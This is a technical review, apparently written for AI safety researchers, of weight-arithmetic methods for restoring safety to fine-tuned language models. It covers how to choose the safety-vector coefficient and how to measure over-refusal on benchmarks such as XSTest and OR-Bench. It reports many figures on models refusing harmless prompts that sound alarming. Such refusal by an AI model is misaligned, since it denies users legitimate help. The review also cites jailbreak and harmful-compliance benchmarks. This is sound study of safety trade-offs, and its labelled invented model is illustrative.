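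Wu and colleagues showed that overshooting can happen when they tested their own method on the coding model at different values of β, which sets the size of the edit relative to the fine-tuning change. The unsafe rate fell until β reached about 0.12 and then rose, while coding scores declined throughout, so every setting above 0.12 was worse than 0.12 on both measures. Only values between about 0.10 and 0.14 kept the unsafe rate below the benchmark. Because the sweep used a coding model and a differently built vector, it makes overshooting plausible for the medical model but doesn't prove it. Rerunning RESTA on the medical model at several smaller values of γ would test the explanation directly.

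Another repair, SafeLoRA, had similar effects. It projects a low-rank update onto directions taken from safety training instead of adding a vector. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) tested it on four datasets. In two Llama models, it improved safety but consistently lowered accuracy. On a science dataset, accuracy fell by nearly 10% in the safest version and by 8% in the most accurate one. In a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the same science data, SafeLoRA made both safety and accuracy worse, which doesn't fit a trade-off curve where lower accuracy comes with greater safety.

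### Whether safety can be separated from capability

Task accuracy would not fall as γ grows if someone could isolate the part of the vector that affects only safety. The task loss would then have neither slope nor curvature in that direction, and γ could be as large as needed for safety. *LSSF* claims to come close, describing the directions it keeps as isolated from general capability.

To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a dataset of jailbreaks until it refused more of them. They then took the resulting weight change, projected it onto their chosen directions and added it to the original model. With full fine-tuning, the results were:

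| Measure | Original model | After jailbreak training | Original plus projected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety on AdvBench | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Safety on DoAnythingNow jailbreaks | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Hard reasoning (BBH) | 68.29 | 20.03 | 68.52 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 81.65 | 35.01 | 81.88 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 82.79 | 80.97 | 84.52 |

The projected change kept all the added safety and avoided a severe loss of reasoning and instruction-following. Low-rank fine-tuning gave similar results. This is good evidence that much of the damage a safety vector causes can be removed.

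The result is weaker evidence that the part of the vector left after projection affects only safety. Projection generally makes an edit smaller, and a smaller edit does less damage whatever its direction. The researchers compared their method with DARE, but DARE enlarges the entries it keeps, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of size. Adding the whole vector at a lower γ would have tested it. The supporting proof also relies on the assumption that changes which suppress general ability don't affect safety, and so won't appear among the strongest directions. But a model also uses general language skills to read harmful prompts, and those skills could easily dominate its responses.

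Task performance fell unusually little in LSSF's two sweeps on the medical task. The first kept the weight at 1 and increased the number of directions retained. Refusals approached 100% once the retention threshold passed 0.8, and BLEU fell only slightly. In the second, restoring refusals took a weight above 2.5, and BLEU again fell only slightly. However, BLEU can miss a wrong dose in a sentence that otherwise matches the reference, and neither sweep measured refusals of harmless requests.

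Ponkshe and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from experiments on five Llama and Qwen models: the main directions of safety training are not specific to safety. In one experiment, they fine-tuned models on maths data mixed with harmful examples, then removed the part of each update that lay along those directions. Harmfulness and maths accuracy fell together, whereas harmfulness should have fallen much faster if the directions were specific to safety. Removing the main directions reduced harmfulness at about the same rate as removing random ones, but hurt accuracy more.

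The main directions of the updates overlapped most between harmful training and maths training. When the models had learned only from safety data, the largest overlap was between safety training and maths training. If the models had a dedicated safety region, the largest overlap should have been between safety training and harmful training, because they change the same behaviour in opposite ways. The same pattern appeared in the models' internal activations, where harmful prompts from two datasets sometimes overlapped less with each other than with maths problems.

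*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) examined whether safety regions found with different datasets converge on the same weights, and concluded that safety is unlikely to have a consistently identifiable region. One reason it gives is that a model has to understand a request before it can refuse it, so refusing depends partly on general ability.

These findings are strong evidence against a clean separation along the main directions, but they don't rule out a weaker direction specific to safety. Cao and colleagues' successful classifier suggests that the activations differ in a usable way even if the main directions overlap. LSSF's directions come from responses to harmful prompts, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues' come from weight changes, and neither group tested the other's. A fairer test of LSSF's claim would be to project a maths update onto LSSF's directions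 and compare the result with a random projection of the same size.

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) argues that the original model's safety can still be recovered after fine-tuning. Its method moved a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model back towards its original behaviour in steps. At each step, the researchers measured the correlation between the fine-tuned model's losses on individual examples and the original model's. By the third step, the correlation was 0.996 on harmful examples, but it had also risen from 0.014 to 0.460 on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions. The paper counts this rise as a recovery of function, but it also means that the repair changed how the model handled harmless requests, not only harmful ones.

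Building the vector differently may better separate its effect on safety from its effect on the task. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* trains one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, then subtracts one weight change from the other. Whatever both copies learned, such as the style of the training answers, should largely cancel out. RESTA doesn't train a model on the opposite behaviour, so its vector includes everything the unaligned model learned from its harmful examples. A vector with less of this unrelated content would lower the slope and curvature of the task loss and so extend the flat part of the curve, but a large enough γ will still reduce task accuracy as long as some overlap remains.

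## Measuring refusal of harmless requests

Task accuracy does not measure over-refusal because the usual tasks, such as sorting news stories or solving maths problems, contain almost no prompts that sound dangerous. If a larger γ makes a model refuse to explain how to kill weeds, a curve of harmful compliance against task accuracy will not show it.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, though they used training rather than weight arithmetic. They used reinforcement learning to teach an "uncensored" version of Llama-3-8B, which answered most harmful requests, to refuse them. Their harmless examples were ordinary Alpaca instructions.

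| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance on SorryBench | 85.7% | 8.2% |
| Refusals of school maths problems (GSM8K) | 0% | 0% |
| Refusals of database questions (SQL-1K) | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Refusals of general chat prompts (Koala) | 5.0% | 6.7% |
| Refusals of harmless JailbreakBench prompts | 10% | 67% |
| Refusals of hard OR-Bench prompts, harmless but alarming | 16.8% | 98.5% |

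Testing only maths would have shown no harm from this training. Task benchmarks do reveal more extreme damage. When the researchers used supervised fine-tuning on the same data instead, the model refused 96% of the maths problems.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, found that accuracy tests can also miss over-refusal caused by a prompt rather than by training. They gave Llama-3-8B a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that stressed safety. The share of hard OR-Bench prompts that it answered fell from 27.3% to 0.7%, while its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, went from 66.9% to 66.7%. Its score on a set of science questions fell by eight points, but no one could tell from that drop alone that the model now answered almost none of the harmless questions that sound alarming.

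### An invented model of the trade-off

The following model is invented, and so are its numbers. Every prompt has a refusal margin, and the language model refuses the prompt when the margin is above zero. Within each group of prompts, the margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Before the repair, the mean margin is −0.5 for harmful prompts and −2 for harmless but alarming ones. Each unit of γ adds 1.5 to the harmful margins and 1.0 to the harmless ones. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then

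harmful refusals = Φ(−0.5 + 1.5γ)

harmless refusals = Φ(−2 + γ).

The last column below gives the extra harmless refusals for each extra harmful refusal since the previous row, in percentage points and before rounding.

| γ | Harmful refusals | Harmless refusals | Price of the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 2% | – |
| 0.5 | 60% | 7% | 0.15 |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 0.38 |
| 1.5 | 96% | 31% | 1.3 |
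| 2 | 99% | 50% | 5.7 |

The last few points of safety add by far the most harmless refusals per point. By γ = 1.5, most harmful margins are already above zero, so raising γ further adds few refusals of harmful prompts. Harmless margins are only now reaching zero in large numbers, so the same increase in γ causes more harmless refusals than before. The trade-off also depends on the mix of prompts a service receives. If it receives 100 alarming but harmless prompts for every harmful one, moving from γ = 1.5 to γ = 2 means refusing about 570 more harmless prompts for each additional harmful prompt refused.

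Maths problems would not reveal this over-refusal. Suppose their mean margin starts at −6 and also rises by 1.0 for each unit of γ. At γ = 2, the model would refuse half of the alarming harmless prompts but only about 3 in 100,000 maths problems.

The share of harmless prompts refused at a given rate of harmful refusals also depends on the safety vector. If a worse vector raised both groups' margins by 1.0 for each unit of γ, reaching 84% harmful refusals would mean refusing 31% of the harmless prompts instead of 16%. A fair comparison of two vectors therefore matches their harmful refusals and then compares their harmless ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) similarly tunes the strength of a rival method, which adds a refusal vector to a model's activations, until its safety is comparable to that of the other methods.

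Real models have something close to these margins. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, define a "refusal preference margin" for a prompt: the log-probability of a refusal minus the log-probability of a helpful answer. Call it m. For a small γ,

m(F + γv) ≈ m(F) + γ(∇m·v),

where ∇m is the slope of the margin with respect to each weight. The invented 1.5 and 1.0 stand for the average of ∇m·v over each group of prompts. Wang and colleagues use a cheaper score based only on the first token of the answer, comparing the probability of typical refusal openings, such as "Sorry", with that of everything else. Either score could show how fast harmless prompts are moving towards refusal before many of them cross the line.

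Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models in *OR-Bench* and found that models that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Because the models were trained differently, the correlation doesn't show how much increasing γ in any one of them would increase its refusals of harmless prompts.

### XSTest and OR-Bench

Ordinary prompts rarely trigger refusals, so researchers have written harmless ones that resemble unsafe requests. The best-known set is XSTest, from Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023). It has 250 safe prompts, 25 of each of ten types. Some use a dangerous word in a harmless sense ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), some have a harmless target (gutting a fish) and some have a harmless setting (building a weapon in Minecraft). Other types cover definitions, historical events and the privacy of fictional characters.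 Another 200 prompts are unsafe counterparts, such as a question about killing a person instead of a Python process. These help identify models that score well on the safe prompts only because they answer everything.

XSTest sorts answers into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. An answer that only offers alternatives is a full refusal, while one that objects to "killing time" and then suggests ways to pass the time is a partial refusal. Röttger and colleagues labelled the answers by hand and then tried two automatic methods. For Llama-2-70B-Chat without a system prompt, the results were:

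| Method | Full refusal | Partial refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling by hand | 14.0% | 15.6% | 29.6% |
| Matching stock phrases | – | – | 26.8% |
| GPT-4 as judge | 12.4% | 3.6% | 16.0% |

The same answers therefore gave an over-refusal rate from 12% to 30%, depending on the counting method and whether partial refusals were included. Phrase matching also made mistakes, such as counting an answer about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because it began "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster". All three methods still ranked the five model set-ups in the same order. Any of them may be good enough for comparing values of γ within one sweep, but rates aren't comparable between papers that count refusals differently.

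A low refusal rate on XSTest is also weak evidence that a model doesn't over-refuse, as Röttger and colleagues acknowledge, because the prompts are short, simple and in English. Cui and colleagues note that Llama-3-70B answers nearly all of them properly, and *ORFuzz* (2025) reports that Mistral-v0.3, Phi-3.5 and Qwen2.5 refused none of the safe ones. For such models, the XSTest refusal rate could stay at zero across a sweep of vector strengths while refusals of harder safe prompts rose.

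OR-Bench, the newer and larger test, has 80,000 harmless prompts in ten categories, including a hard subset of about 1,000. It also has 600 toxic prompts. Cui and colleagues had a language model write toxic prompts and turn each into five harmless ones, and three other models then voted on whether the results were safe. The hard subset contains prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. Cui and colleagues count refusals by keyword matching on the full set and with GPT-4 on the hard and toxic prompts.

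The hard subset should be more sensitive to changes in γ, but its refusal rate doesn't estimate how often real users would meet a refusal, because its prompts were selected for having been refused by models. Some of them may also deserve refusal. Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote are actually toxic, or roughly 1,400 of the 80,000. Models are more likely to refuse those prompts, so they could make up a higher share of the hard subset than of the full set.

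The same model can get very different scores on the same test. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 4.9% of hard OR-Bench prompts in Xue and colleagues' tests and 85.2% in Wang and colleagues', although both teams detected refusals by matching stock phrases. When building their vectors, Wang and colleagues kept only prompts that the model leaned towards refusing. If they chose their test prompts in a similar way, that might explain part of the gap. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of openly available models, warns that over-refusal depends heavily on the benchmark, the evaluator and the mix of prompts.

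*Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) generates difficult harmless prompts for each model, 450,000 in all. This helps when XSTest is too easy for a model. A sweep over γ, however, must use the same prompts for every value, because a change in the refusal rate could otherwise come from a harder set of prompts.

### What papers on weight arithmetic report

RESTA, LSSF and another repair method, SafeGene, appear to report no test of over-refusal, so their results can't rule out the over-refusal described in the invented model. Other studies of repair strength also compare safety with ability. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) varies a merging weight from 0.1 to 0.9 and plots frontiers of task performance against harmful compliance. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) strengthens selected parts of a model by factors of 2 to 4 and tabulates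 safety and general reasoning. A frontier based on only these two measures can include a setting at which the model refuses half of all alarming but harmless prompts.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*, did test RESTA for over-refusal. They applied the version that uses DARE to Llama-2-7B-Chat. Refusals rose from 8.0% to 66.3% on XSTest and from 4.7% to 41.6% on OKTest, a similar set of harmless prompts. The model's average score on knowledge, reasoning and maths fell by only one point, from 40.4 to 39.4. (The two refusal scores may be in the wrong columns, since 41.6% is a whole number of XSTest's 250 prompts and 66.3% isn't. Either way, the increase is large.)

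This result shows that a capability score can badly miss over-refusal, but it is a harsh test of RESTA because Llama-2-7B-Chat had lost no safety to fine-tuning. λ in RESTA's algebra was therefore zero, and any positive γ overcorrected. Despite the extra refusals, harmful compliance under four kinds of jailbreak attack rose from 21.0% to 35.5% on prompts held out from training.

Zhao and colleagues' own safety vector did better. To make it, they trained a copy of the model to make harmful answers less likely, then subtracted the original model's weights from the copy's. Adding this vector cut harmful compliance on the same held-out prompts to 7.0%, but raised refusals on the two harmless sets to between 10% and 13%. They report that a larger coefficient on this vector makes the model safer but increases over-refusal.

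Hazra and colleagues report much more encouraging results for Safety Arithmetic. Each of their percentages corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 230, so the table also includes the implied counts.

| Model | XSTest refusals before | XSTest refusals after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 chat model | 17.8% (41) | 8.7% (20) |
| Mistral chat model | 5.2% (12) | 5.7% (13) |
| WizardMath | 6.1% (14) | 2.6% (6) |
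| LlamaMath | 10.4% (24) | 7.4% (17) |
| EvolCodeAlpaca (code) | 7.4% (17) | 5.7% (13) |

Mistral refused one more harmless prompt, which is too small a change to mean anything. Llama-2 refused 21 fewer, and its harmful compliance also fell. The invented model can't produce the Llama-2 result, because in that model a larger γ always increases refusal of both harmful and harmless requests.

These figures don't isolate the effect of γ. Besides changing the weights, Safety Arithmetic adds a second vector to the model's activations at every layer to steer it towards safe answers. The XSTest scores reflect both changes together, so the activation change could have caused the improvement, or hidden an increase in refusals of harmless requests caused by the weight change. Each model also has only one repaired version. Isolating γ would require running XSTest after the weight change alone, at several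 values of γ.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to plot over-refusal against the coefficient of a safety vector. Choudhary and colleagues' merged models answered fewer harmless prompts than the original, but they measured this only at equal merging weights. Ponkshe and colleagues came closest, running XSTest on two small Qwen-2.5 models while varying how much of a fine-tuning update they kept or removed. Refusals stayed at about 3–4% in one model and 5–6% in the other, which is some evidence that over-refusal didn't distort their safety results. But they weren't adding a safety vector at increasing strength, and XSTest may be too easy for Qwen models to reveal much.

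Work on activations comes closer to the missing experiment. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) adds a refusal direction to models' activations at different strengths and measures refusals of harmful and harmless prompts. Refusals of harmful prompts increased, but the best strength varied by model and language group. Testing values of γ only on English prompts could therefore miss over-refusal in other languages.

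### What causes over-refusal

Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to words such as "kill" instead of the meaning of the whole request. Xue and colleagues extend this explanation to harmless wording that appears in harmful training prompts. For example, with the harmful intent removed, a prompt about breaking into a locked filing cabinet and stealing documents becomes a request to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally. Before safety training, their Llama-3 model refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up prompts. After training on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples, it refused 71% of them and 45% of much looser paraphrases.

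Chen and colleagues trace over-refusal to the training updates. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, different harmful examples change the weights in similar directions, so their effects accumulate. Those directions are closer to the update for refusing a harmless prompt that sounds alarming than to the update for answering it. Learning to refuse harmful prompts can therefore raise the refusal margin of harmless ones, even when every training label is correct. Harmful and harmless prompts also look distinct in the model's middle layers but overlap more in later ones, though this evidence comes from two-dimensional plots.

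A safety vector probably increases refusals of harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful answers, much as Bhardwaj and colleagues build their unaligned model. Refusals of harmless prompts in XSTest and OKTest fell to zero, while harmful compliance under attack rose from 21% to 86%. Because the fine-tuning reduced both justified and unjustified refusals, a vector that reverses such training should tend to bring both back.

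Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts can be partly separated. Wang and colleagues found one direction in Llama-2-7B-Chat's activations for refusals of harmful prompts and another for refusals of harmless ones. Removing the second direction made the model answer every hard OR-Bench prompt, but harmful compliance also rose from 2.3% to 46.1%. When they removed only the part of the second direction that it did not share with the first, the model answered 65.6% of the hard prompts, compared with 14.8% originally, and harmful compliance was 3.1%.

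Better training data can also reduce refusals of harmless prompts. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 harmless prompts made from their harmful training data. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused 59% of hard OR-Bench prompts instead of nearly 100%, but harmful compliance on SorryBench was 8.0% instead of 1.4%. Similarly, the training set for an unaligned model could include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, paired with the safety-trained model's own responses. The two models would then differ less on such prompts, so the safety vector should have less effect on how the fine-tuned model answers them.

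A better direction can also reduce over-refusal without lowering the coefficient. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to find a refusal direction, instead of taking the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts. At any given rate of over-refusal on XSTest, their direction made models refuse more harmful requests than the average-difference direction did.

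## Ways to choose the coefficient

Some methods set γ without running the repaired model, while others test dozens of settings or train the coefficient directly. Any method that involves testing needs two separate sets of prompts, a selection set for choosing γ and a test set for measuring the chosen model once. The table lists the methods roughly from least to most compute.

| Method | Data needed | Repaired models to test |
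|---|---|---|
| Fixed default | None | None |
| Scaling from the weights | No prompts, but the pretrained model's weights | None |
| Grid search | Harmful prompts and task examples | One per value of γ |
| Rule with limits | The same, plus harmless prompts that sound dangerous | One per value of γ |
| Learned coefficients | Harmful prompts with safe answers, and task examples | None, but one short training run |
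| Automatic search | Harmful prompts and task examples | Usually dozens or more |

### A fixed default

The easiest option is to copy a published value, such as Bhardwaj and colleagues' γ = 0.5, which requires no data and avoids overfitting the coefficient. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) found that when they added task vectors together, coefficients between 0.3 and 0.5 came close to the best result in many cases. But the best value varied widely between experiments, so they recommend tuning it each time, which takes fairly little compute because a new coefficient requires no retraining.

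A default coefficient fails when the new vector is much longer or shorter than the vector the default was chosen for. In *Model Merging in the Essential Subspace* (2026), the best coefficient fell as the number of merged tasks rose, probably because the combined update grew longer.

### A scaling computed from the weights

EnchTable, the method of Wu and colleagues, adjusts for the vector's length automatically. It has a coarse step for the whole model and a fine step for each layer.

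The coarse step is the ratio of norms described earlier. With P for the pretrained model's weights, the coefficient is

α = β‖F − P‖ ÷ ‖v‖,

with β = 0.1, so αv is always a tenth as long as the fine-tuning change, whatever the length of v.

The fine step then shrinks the vector in layers where it overlaps with the task:

1. For each layer, apply singular value decomposition to the safety vector and to the fine-tuning change. Each gives a set of output directions, a set of input directions and their singular values.
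2. Keep the strongest half of each set. The fraction, 0.5, is the second number that Wu and colleagues fix by hand.
3. Place the safety and task directions side by side, the output directions in a matrix A and the input directions in a matrix B, and put the singular values in a diagonal matrix Σ.
4. Compute the interference score s = ‖(AᵀA − I) Σ (BᵀB − I)‖₁, where I is the identity matrix.
5. Add αe⁻ˢv to the layer's weights.

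The matrix AᵀA holds the dot product of every pair of output directions. Subtracting I removes each direction's product with itself, which leaves only the overlaps between the safety and task directions. If these don't overlap, s is 0 and the layer gets the full αv.

Suppose each matrix has only one direction, the output and input overlaps are both 0.5, and the singular values are 0.5 for safety and 1.5 for the task. If ‖·‖₁ means the sum of all absolute entries, s = 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.5 + 1.5) = 0.5, and the layer gets 61% of αv. It can also mean the largest column sum, which gives s = 0.375 and 69%. The two results differ much more with thousands of directions, so anyone reimplementing the method should check the published code.

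The example also shows that the fine step partly undoes the coarse one. The score includes the singular values of the unscaled vector, so lengthening v without changing its direction raises s and shrinks the edit.

Scaling from the weights needs no prompts, but it replaces the choice of γ with a choice of β. The default β of 0.1 is at the lower edge of the range that worked for Wu and colleagues' coding model. They frame their goal as an optimisation problem with an upper limit on unsafe behaviour, but the algorithm never measures that behaviour, so it can't guarantee the limit. The version that edits only attention layers gave unsafe rates of 2.9%, 0.9% and 0.3% on the three Llama-3 models, against a benchmark of 3.0%. The rate was 5.4% on a Qwen2.5 model and 15.0% on a Mistral model.

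A ratio of lengths also cannot show whether a vector points in a useful direction. Wu and colleagues train their unaligned model on a linear approximation of the network, which is meant to give a purer safety vector. When they trained it normally and kept the same scaling, the coding model's unsafe rate was 63.7% instead of 2.9%, and its coding score was also lower.

### A grid search

A grid search tests the repaired model at several values of γ on the selection set and keeps the value with the best score. The grid should include zero, which leaves the model unmodified, so that the chosen model can't score worse than the unmodified one on the selection set. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *HR-Merge*, which describes a method for improving merged models.

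A coefficient that scores better on the selection set can still score worse on the test set. Huang and colleagues used 21 evaluations to retune an image model's coefficient around its existing value of 1.9. The selection set favoured 1.95, which lowered the test score by 0.09 points. That loss is tiny, but it shows how a search can fit noise in the selection set. *GeNeX* (2026) calls this problem validation overfitting and lists small selection sets and frequent checks among the factors that make it worse.

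Choosing the coefficient with the lowest measured harmful compliance rate can make it look safer than it is. Suppose we test ten coefficients on 100 prompts each, and all have a true rate of 10%. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is 3 points. If the ten errors were independent, the lowest measured rate would average about 5.4%, little more than half the true rate. Testing every coefficient on the same prompts makes the errors similar and reduces this bias, but the chosen coefficient still needs to be tested on new prompts.

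Huang and colleagues also derive a bound on what selection can cost. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen model's true accuracy is no more than ε below the original's, where

ε = √(2ρL/(n − 1)) + 14L/(3(n − 1)), with L = ln(2K/δ).

Here n is the number of selection examples, K the number of candidates, and ρ the share of examples on which the two models differ. The same calculation should work for harmful compliance if ρ is the share of prompts on which the judge's label changes. For 500 prompts, 21 values of γ, ρ = 30% and δ = 5%, ε is 15.3 points. Doubling the number of γ values raises ε only to 16.4, while doubling the number of prompts lowers it to 9.5, so adding prompts helps more than using a coarser grid.

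The bound is too loose to confirm small differences. In Huang and colleagues' experiments it allowed a loss of 8 to 16 points, more than any gain they observed. A safety vector can cut harmful compliance by far more than that, so such a bound could confirm that a repair helps, but not that γ = 0.6 is better than γ = 0.5. The bound also holds only if selection and test examples come from the same distribution, so it would not cover new kinds of harmful prompt.

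In practice, small selection sets have done better than the bound suggests. *Dynamic Fisher-weighted Model Merging via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) reports that using 5% of the validation data gave nearly the same test accuracy as using all of it, in a single run with a small language model. But the rate of a rare failure is harder to estimate than accuracy. If a repaired model answers 2% of harmful prompts, a selection set of 100 such prompts will produce about two failures, and one more or fewer changes the measured rate by half.

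The binary search in *Model Merging in the Essential Subspace* is a faster alternative that repeatedly halves the range from 0 to 2. It suits finding the point where a measurement crosses a threshold once, such as the largest γ that lowers accuracy by no more than two points. Six tests can find this value to within about 0.03 if accuracy falls steadily as γ increases and the measurements are precise enough. The search is less suitable for finding the lowest harmful compliance, because noise near the minimum can make it keep the wrong half of the range.

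A grid search also needs a single score to optimise. If that score is task accuracy, the search will usually pick γ = 0, since adding a safety vector rarely improves accuracy. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* could select on task performance because it averages the fine-tuned model with the original, which sometimes improves the task score. Minimising harmful compliance alone tends to lead to large values of γ that cause over-refusal.

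### A rule with limits

One way to choose the coefficient is to set a limit on side effects, then pick the value that makes the repair most effective within that limit. Ilharco and colleagues did this in one experiment, where they subtracted task vectors from CLIP to make it worse at a chosen task, such as recognising traffic signs, while protecting its general ability. They tried coefficients from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 on held-out data, and kept the highest one at which the model retained at least 95% of the pretrained model's accuracy on a control task, ImageNet.

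The largest CLIP model scored 75.5% on ImageNet, so the minimum was 71.7%. The selected models averaged 72.9% on ImageNet, while accuracy on the tasks they were meant to forget fell from 64.8% to 19.0%.

"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" describes a similar rule for making GPT-2, an early language model, less toxic. The researchers trained a copy on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector at coefficients from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They reported the largest coefficient that kept perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, within 0.5 points of the original on Wikipedia text. In the largest version they reported, perplexity rose from 16.4 to 16.9, while the share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%.

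Their rule doesn't use the toxicity score at all. It assumes that a larger coefficient always removes more of the unwanted behaviour. Wu and colleagues' sweep, in which the unsafe rate began to rise again above β = 0.12, shows that this can fail for safety vectors. It's safer to measure harmful compliance too, and to choose the γ that

minimises harmful compliance,
subject to accuracy lost ≤ a and over-refusal ≤ b.

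A 95% limit can also be too loose for a fine-tuned model. For RESTA's maths model, it would allow a loss of 1.3 points, more than a third of the gain from fine-tuning. Limiting the share of that gain that can be lost avoids this problem.

The invented margin model from the discussion of over-refusal shows how the rule works. Suppose task accuracy is 60 − 2γ², in per cent:

| γ | Harmful compliance | Task accuracy | Over-refusal |
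|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 60% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 59.5% | 7% |
| 1 | 16% | 58% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 4% | 55.5% | 31% |
| 2 | 1% | 52% | 50% |

If the limits are a 2-point loss of accuracy and 10% over-refusal, only γ = 0 and γ = 0.5 qualify, and the rule selects γ = 0.5. If the over-refusal limit is raised to 20%, γ = 1 also qualifies and is selected, which lowers harmful compliance from 40% to 16% with the same model and vector. The choice of γ therefore depends on the limits, and setting them is a value judgement about how many harmless questions it is acceptable to refuse in order to prevent one harmful answer.

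Once the limits are set, a finer grid near the boundary is worth testing. At γ = 0.7, over-refusal is 9.7%, still within the 10% limit, and harmful compliance is 29% instead of 40%. Raising the over-refusal limit beyond 20% would not help on this grid, because γ = 1 already reaches the maximum allowed drop in accuracy.

Measurement noise matters most close to a limit. With 250 harmless prompts, the size of XSTest's safe set, γ = 0.7 would appear to break the 10% limit about two times in five, and γ = 0.8, whose true over-refusal rate is 11.5%, would appear to meet it about one time in four. A stricter rule requires the measured rate plus two standard errors to stay under the limit, which here allows at most 17 refusals. If only γ = 0 meets the limits, the vector is not good enough, and it is better to build a new one than to loosen the limits.

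### One learned coefficient per layer

A single γ treats every layer alike. Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, train a separate coefficient for each layer instead. They first weaken a safety-trained model with 320 harmful examples, then train a low-rank add-on that makes the weakened copy behave like the original again. This add-on serves as the safety vector. They keep the 70% of its layers that respond most strongly to harmful text relative to harmless text, freeze them, and add them to a fine-tuned model. Only the coefficients γₗ, one for each remaining layer, then change. They all start at 1, and training minimises

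C(safe) + 0.1 Σ(γₗ − 1)² + 0.01 Σ|γₗ| + 0.5 C(task).

- C(safe) is the prediction error on safe answers to 64 harmful prompts. It falls as the model becomes more likely to give those answers.
- The anchor term, 0.1 Σ(γₗ − 1)², penalises coefficients for moving away from 1.
- The sparsity term, 0.01 Σ|γₗ|, penalises large coefficients, to switch off layers that don't help.
- C(task) is the prediction error on 64 examples from the fine-tuning task, which protects task accuracy.

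The sparsity term is probably too weak to bring any coefficient to zero. Close to zero, the anchor pulls a coefficient towards 1 twenty times as hard as the sparsity term pulls it towards 0. If the examples had no influence, the two penalties would balance at γₗ = 0.95. The training is also short, with five passes at a learning rate of 0.001. If the optimiser is Adam or a similar method and takes one step per example, a coefficient can move by only about 0.6 in total.

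Wang, Kou and colleagues tested whether learning the coefficients helps by comparing Qwen2.5-7B models that used learned coefficients with ones that used coefficients fixed at 1. For each task, they measured harmful compliance on the same 1,733 BeaverTails prompts. The values in the last column are calculated from the sizes of the test sets, assuming that the two models' answers are independent.

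| Task | Harmful compliance, fixed → learned | Accuracy, fixed → learned | Standard error of accuracy difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 35.26% → 34.28% | 90.36% → 90.91% | 0.47 points |
| Film reviews (SST2) | 36.35% → 34.85% | 95.64% → 96.56% | 0.93 points |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 36.47% → 35.03% | 88.55% → 88.61% | 0.45 points |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 35.72% → 34.16% | 87.22% → 87.86% | 0.82 points |

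Learning the coefficient lowered harmful compliance by 0.98 to 1.56 points and raised accuracy by 0.06 to 0.92 points. None of the accuracy gains is much larger than its standard error. The largest, on film reviews, is eight more correct answers out of 872.

If the answers were independent, the standard error of each difference in harmful compliance would be 1.6 points, which is more than any of the gains. The real error is probably smaller because both models answered the same prompts. It is about √(f/n), where n is the number of prompts and f is the share of them on which the two models' labels differ. The published averages don't give f. If f is 5%, the error is 0.5 points, and a gain of 1.5 points would be convincing. If f is 20%, the error is 1.1 points, and the same gain could easily be chance.

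All four tasks improved, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the tasks share the same prompts and safety add-on, so they are not independent tests. Learning the coefficients may well help a little. Repeating the training with different sets of 64 harmful prompts would show whether the gain is stable.

Even if the gain from learning the coefficients is real, it accounts for only about a tenth of the reduction in harmful compliance. The average rate on BeaverTails was 49.6% after fine-tuning, 36.0% with every coefficient fixed at 1, and 34.6% with learned coefficients. A default of 1 therefore worked well here, but it may not carry over to RESTA, because SafeGene's add-on was trained to restore safe answers at that strength. The ablation also omits an obvious alternative, a single coefficient for all layers chosen on the same 128 examples.

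A more serious gap in the objective is that it does little to discourage over-refusal, because its harmless examples all come from the fine-tuning task. Adding harmless prompts that sound alarming, paired with helpful answers, to C(task) would at least penalize refusals of such prompts.

### Automatic search

Zhao, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *The Forgotten Shield*, used an automatic search to repair medical models that read both images and text. They added two vectors to the general model, one for safety and one for medical skill, each with its own coefficient. Before the search, they removed the part of the safety vector that pointed along the medical one and scaled both vectors to length 1.

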